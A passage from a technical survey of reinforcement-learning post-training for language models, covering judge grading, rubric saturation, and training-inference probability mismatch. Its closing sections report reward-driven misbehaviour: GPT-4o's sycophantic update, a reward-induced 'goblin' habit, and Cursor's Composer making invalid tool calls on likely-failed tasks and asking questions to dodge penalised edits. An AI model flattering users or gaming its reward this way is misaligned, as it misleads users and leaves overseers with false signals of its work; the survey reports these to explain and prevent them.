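Having the judge compare answers is the most direct remedy for ties. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 which of two answers was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. For pairs that had tied when graded separately but had different reference scores, the direct comparison agreed with the reference scores 78.5% of the time.

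With four answers, however, comparing every pair did worse than grading each answer separately. The share of the gain fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, and the comparisons took more than twice as much text as the separate grades. The results suggest that switching to comparisons doesn't help if the judge compares badly. In GRPO, a wrong choice between two answers pushes the policy in the wrong direction, whereas a tie does no harm.

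Group grades also lack a fixed standard. Yang and colleagues point out that the best of several poor translations may still get a high score. GRPO has this limitation even with absolute grades, because it subtracts the group's average. But absolute grades for equally poor answers would be close together, so leaving out the division would keep the updates small. A grader that looks for differences within each group can turn a minor point of style into a large gap in grades.

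Training a judge helps when its examples resemble the choices it will face. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on sound reasoning alongside copies with deliberate errors. On new mathematics problems, it ranked the sound version above a flawed one 99% of the time. However, the test only measured whether the model could tell good from bad, and the researchers did not report how well it separates good plans from excellent ones. In the translation study, the form of grading mattered more than extra training. The small model that graded translations one at a time put 48.6% of pairs in the right order after reinforcement learning, while the group grader ordered 62.3% correctly before reinforcement learning and 64.4% after.

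Refined rubrics are easier to inspect, but a poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of rubric on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| From the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
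| From the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Refined as in *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 64.8% |

In this separate test, the refinement from *Chasing the Tail* added less than one point to rubrics that a model had written while seeing sample answers. With 350 pairs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from seeing the sample answers, which did not help Llama.

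Shen and colleagues address saturation one criterion at a time. Their method starts with eight sample answers, and if more than two of them meet a criterion, it splits that criterion into narrower ones. It also drops criteria that overlap and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This last filter removes many bad criteria, but it would also remove a good one on which the weaker model really did better.

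Developers can also fit a rubric to known outcomes. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) revised a rubric until a judge's verdicts better matched whether AI agents had completed their tasks. The judge then passed 11.5% of failed attempts on new tasks, compared with 17.3% under a generic rubric. The difference is only three attempts, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

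Even a well-refined rubric can saturate again. It separates answers like those used to write it, but once a policy learns to meet every criterion, its good and excellent answers get the same score. Developers would then need to refine the rubric using newer and better answers, much as they collect new labels for a reward model when the policy's outputs no longer resemble the labeled ones.

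## Reports from large training runs and released products

A policy can leave an objective's valid range before its first update, whereas a judge's scores usually saturate late in training. In large runs, developers sample answers with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. This violates PPO's assumption that the policy that generated the answers is exactly the one that training starts from.

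### Same weights, different probabilities

The difference comes mostly from rounding. BF16, the usual number format for training, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first, then adding the result to 256, gives 258. The sampling and training programs add numbers in different orders, and the small differences accumulate.

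The mismatch between sampling and training software barely affects most tokens, but it affects a few a lot. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampling software produced "that", while the training software gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line. In a training run with a smaller model, the largest gap in log probability before any update was about 1. This is a probability ratio of about 2.7 or 0.37, far outside PPO's usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which the sampling software gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave 0.

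Low-probability tokens are the most exposed to gaps in log probability. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the gap that is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The bound is 99 times larger for a token with a probability of 1% than for one with a probability of 99%.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem because they send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is used. In an example from Li and colleagues, who proposed trust region masking, such a switch gives a token a probability of 0.9 in the sampling software but 0.001 in the training software. They give the ratio as about 900, but by their own definition it is about 0.001. A ratio of 900 would require the two probabilities to be reversed. That case should cause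 trouble less often, because the sampling software would pick the token only once in a thousand tries.

### Whether the mismatch causes collapse

Large runs collapse for many reasons, so a mismatch in a failed run could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests this with VeXact, sampling software whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. The first test used a simple policy gradient with one update per batch on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with ordinary sampling software, but reached 0.753 with VeXact.

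The second test used GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, with several updates per batch. GRPO needs the old policy's probabilities, and developers can recompute them with the training software or keep the ones the sampling software used.

| Source of the old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Recomputed by the training software | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero |
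| Kept from the sampling software | Fell to about 0.4 |
| Identical in both (VeXact) | Stayed around 0.93 |

Recomputing the probabilities with the training software makes every ratio exactly 1 at the start, so the objective treats the answers as if that software's version of the policy had generated them. Keeping the sampling probabilities corrects the ratio, but the gradient still improves the training version of the policy, and this may not improve the sampling version. In the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens moved in the direction opposite to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

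*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the sampling version's reward should therefore be the real objective. This seems right, since users normally receive answers from fast sampling software too.

VeXact provides the control group that reports from large runs usually lack, because only the sampling software changed. The GRPO result held for three random seeds and for a small Llama model, but the experiments covered only mathematics.

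### The Qwen team's experiments

Zheng and colleagues, whose first-order approximation requires every probability ratio to stay near 1, tested that condition at a much larger scale. They split each ratio into two factors:

(training software's old probability / sampling software's old probability) × (new probability / training software's old probability).

The first factor is the mismatch. The second is staleness, which grows as the optimiser takes more steps on the same answers.

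The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, trained on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers could run to 32,768 tokens, and each update used 1,024 answers. Sampling was done in FP8, a format even coarser than BF16, to make the test harder. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total.

With one update per batch, there is no staleness, so only the mismatch matters. The baseline multiplied each token's update by the first factor, a form of importance weighting.

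| Method, one update per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline with importance correction | Stable, best score |
| Baseline, with the loss divided by answer length | Stable, lower score |
| No importance correction | Rapid collapse, with a sharp fall in entropy |
| Baseline, with the sampling software's experts reused in training | Smaller mismatch, no better score |
| Reused experts, no importance correction | Rapid collapse |

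Reusing experts, called routing replay, reduces the mismatch but also changes the objective, because training improves a policy whose experts are fixed in advance, while the deployed model selects its own experts.

Zheng and colleagues then took two, four or eight updates per batch. With two or four, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or routing replay. With two updates, replay worked better when it reused the experts that the training software had chosen for the old policy. With four or eight, that method could not keep training stable, and reusing the experts that the sampling software had chosen worked better.

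Their suggested explanation is that the training software's own choices leave the first update on each batch unchanged, whereas the sampling software's choices alter every update. Using the training software's choices therefore keeps half the updates free of this bias when there are two per batch, but only one in eight when there are eight. With eight, the extra stability from using the sampling software's choices matters more than the bias.

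Once training was stable, the recipes reached similar peak scores. In a test with another model, three starting points trained on answers from different frontier models also ended up at about the same level. This suggests that stability affected how long a run could keep improving more than how good the model could become.

Some of these results conflict with smaller studies. Ma and colleagues had earlier found that reusing the sampling software's choice of experts helped even with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues point out that those runs were shorter and easier, since they lasted at most 180 steps and sampled in BF16. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, R1-Distill-Llama-8B also needed clipping, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably without it.

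In the DPPO experiments, clipping relative to recomputed probabilities led to collapse. Zheng and colleagues clipped the same way and their runs did not collapse, probably because they also corrected for the mismatch separately. Their experiments were realistic in scale, but each update took 5 to 6 GPU-hours, so a thousand-step run would take more than 5,000. They report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences between methods are uncertain.

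### Correcting the ratio

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, the correction that many training libraries now include. It multiplies each token's update by the mismatch ratio but caps that ratio so no single token dominates. Zheng and colleagues used it with a cap of 5.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) analyses a side effect of the cap. Adding the same amount to every reward normally leaves the expected update unchanged, but this no longer holds when the ratio is capped.

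Suppose the sampling software gives tokens A and B probabilities of 10% and 90%, while the training software gives them 40% and 60%. The ratios of training to sampling probability are then 4 and 0.67. If every answer earns a reward of 1, A's samples raise A's score by 0.1 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on average, and B's samples lower it by 0.24, so the two cancel. Capping the ratio at 2 halves the increase, and training makes A less likely even though both tokens earn the same reward. Subtracting the group's average reward removes this bias here, because all the advantages are then zero. But Han and Hu show that some bias generally remains when the ratios apply to single tokens.

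In trust region masking, Li and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the two policies at every token and drop the whole answer from the update if any token exceeds a threshold. They reason that one badly mismatched token affects everything after it, so the rest of the answer is no longer a reliable sample.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. PPO's clipping increased the mismatch and lowered the score compared with plain token-level importance weighting. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of 0.05 on the largest divergence, or 0.001 on the average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 worked only when combined, because the first catches outliers and the second limits accumulated drift.

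The paper's improvement guarantee doesn't explain this success. The guarantee holds only if every answer the policy could write passes the test, in which case nothing is masked. The threshold of 0.05 is also 500 times the value in the paper's worked example of the bound. Li and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and recommend checking that the acceptance rate, the share of answers that pass, is at least 70%.

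Masking also penalises long answers. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, training would reject about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared several such corrections with VeXact. Capping token ratios and also rejecting badly mismatched answers came closest to the run without a mismatch, but the right thresholds are hard to choose without such a reference run.

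### Numerical precision

A more direct remedy is to reduce the rounding error. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced BF16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 is eight times more precise but covers a much smaller range, with a largest value of about 66,000. In their measurements, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

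They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 solvable problems used in the DPPO experiments. A reliable method should get close to 100% on these problems. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training library.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token ratios | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed later |
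| GRPO with masking of whole answers | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain importance-weighted policy gradient | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 did not make the original model better at mathematics, so the benefit came from training. Sampling in the much more precise FP32 while training in BF16 also prevented collapse, but made sampling nearly three times slower. Both changes reduced the mismatch and both prevented collapse, which is good evidence that the mismatch mattered. FP16 also helped on a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

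Qi and colleagues call BF16 the root cause of the mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Beyond Precision*. They found that the mismatch and gradient noise grew together during training, and that smaller updates kept the mismatch down. If rounding were the whole explanation, the mismatch should not depend so strongly on the learning rate. Their remedy is a schedule that lowers the learning rate.

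The two explanations are compatible. Rounding creates the initial differences, and training can move the weights to a region where the model amplifies those differences. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. FP16 isn't necessary, since the Qwen runs remained stable with FP8 sampling when the objective included the right corrections.

### Warning signs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), working at ByteDance, describe four failed runs training Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools while reasoning. Learning was steady until the size of the gradient suddenly exploded. The usual fixes did not help, and even the runs with one update per batch failed, which led them to suspect the software. *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch*, a set of slides on this work, lists two warning signs: unusual swings in entropy and reward, and a simultaneous explosion in the gradient and in perplexity, which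 is higher when the sampled text has lower probability under the training software.

A growing mismatch can be an earlier sign of collapse. Qi and colleagues found it before every collapse, while the mismatch stayed bounded in stable runs. The comparison matters because failed runs alone would not show how often healthy runs have the same symptoms.

Practitioners also log how uneven the importance weights are. The *Training-Inference Mismatch* documentation for the training library SWIFT defines an effective sample size that equals 1 when all weights are the same. If 511 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size falls to 0.07, so the batch of 512 counts as about 36 equally weighted answers.

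Some common measures do not detect the problem. When the run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* recomputed the old probabilities, its KL estimates stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. These estimates compared the training software's new probabilities with its old ones and left out the sampling software's probabilities. Microsoft (2026) describes a different instability in models that use tools, which may also not show up in the overall entropy, reward and KL divergence. Text returned by a tool puts the model in contexts that are unlikely under the reference model, and averages over all tokens can hide what happens in those contexts.

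Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises developers who see this to examine each component of the reward separately. Verma used one or a few GPUs, so the case shows that this can happen but not how common it is in large runs.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Evaluation scores exposed the problem in Verma's run, but not in the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

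The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

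A small shift in weights can have this effect. As an invented example, suppose making an answer more flattering lowers the primary reward by 1 and raises the feedback reward by 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it raises the total by 0.2, so training now encourages it. A reward that is harmless at one weight can thus become harmful when its weight increases slightly.

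OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That user test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding errors there. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

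This account shows that the problem got through the developer's checks, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account gives the reward weights or describes a run with one change removed. The accounts also do not establish whether users' ratings already favoured flattery in ordinary answers.

### Goblins and broken tool calls

In 2026 OpenAI traced another habit to a reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, some users later complained that it appeared in almost every conversation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports OpenAI's explanation that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of responses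 but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other responses.

A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4, but retiring the personality would have removed most of them anyway, so the drop is weak evidence about the underlying habit. GPT-5.5 is better evidence because it never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

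The episode resembles Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, in which they planted a bonus for a superficial feature, except that OpenAI had to work backwards from the behaviour to the cause. The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. The OpenAI episode also shows that the effect can reach a released product. Both OpenAI episodes became public after users noticed something strange. Habits that users enjoy or overlook are probably less likely to prompt a public account, so these reports can't show how common the problem is.

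Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Real-time RL for Composer* that it originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward. Training made other failed attempts less likely, so Composer learned to make invalid calls more often on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

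Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a question left no edit to penalise. Damani and colleagues' model similarly gave empty answers, which a reward for correctness prevented. Clarifying questions are harder to deal with because a good programmer sometimes asks one before a risky edit, and penalising every question would discourage the useful ones too.
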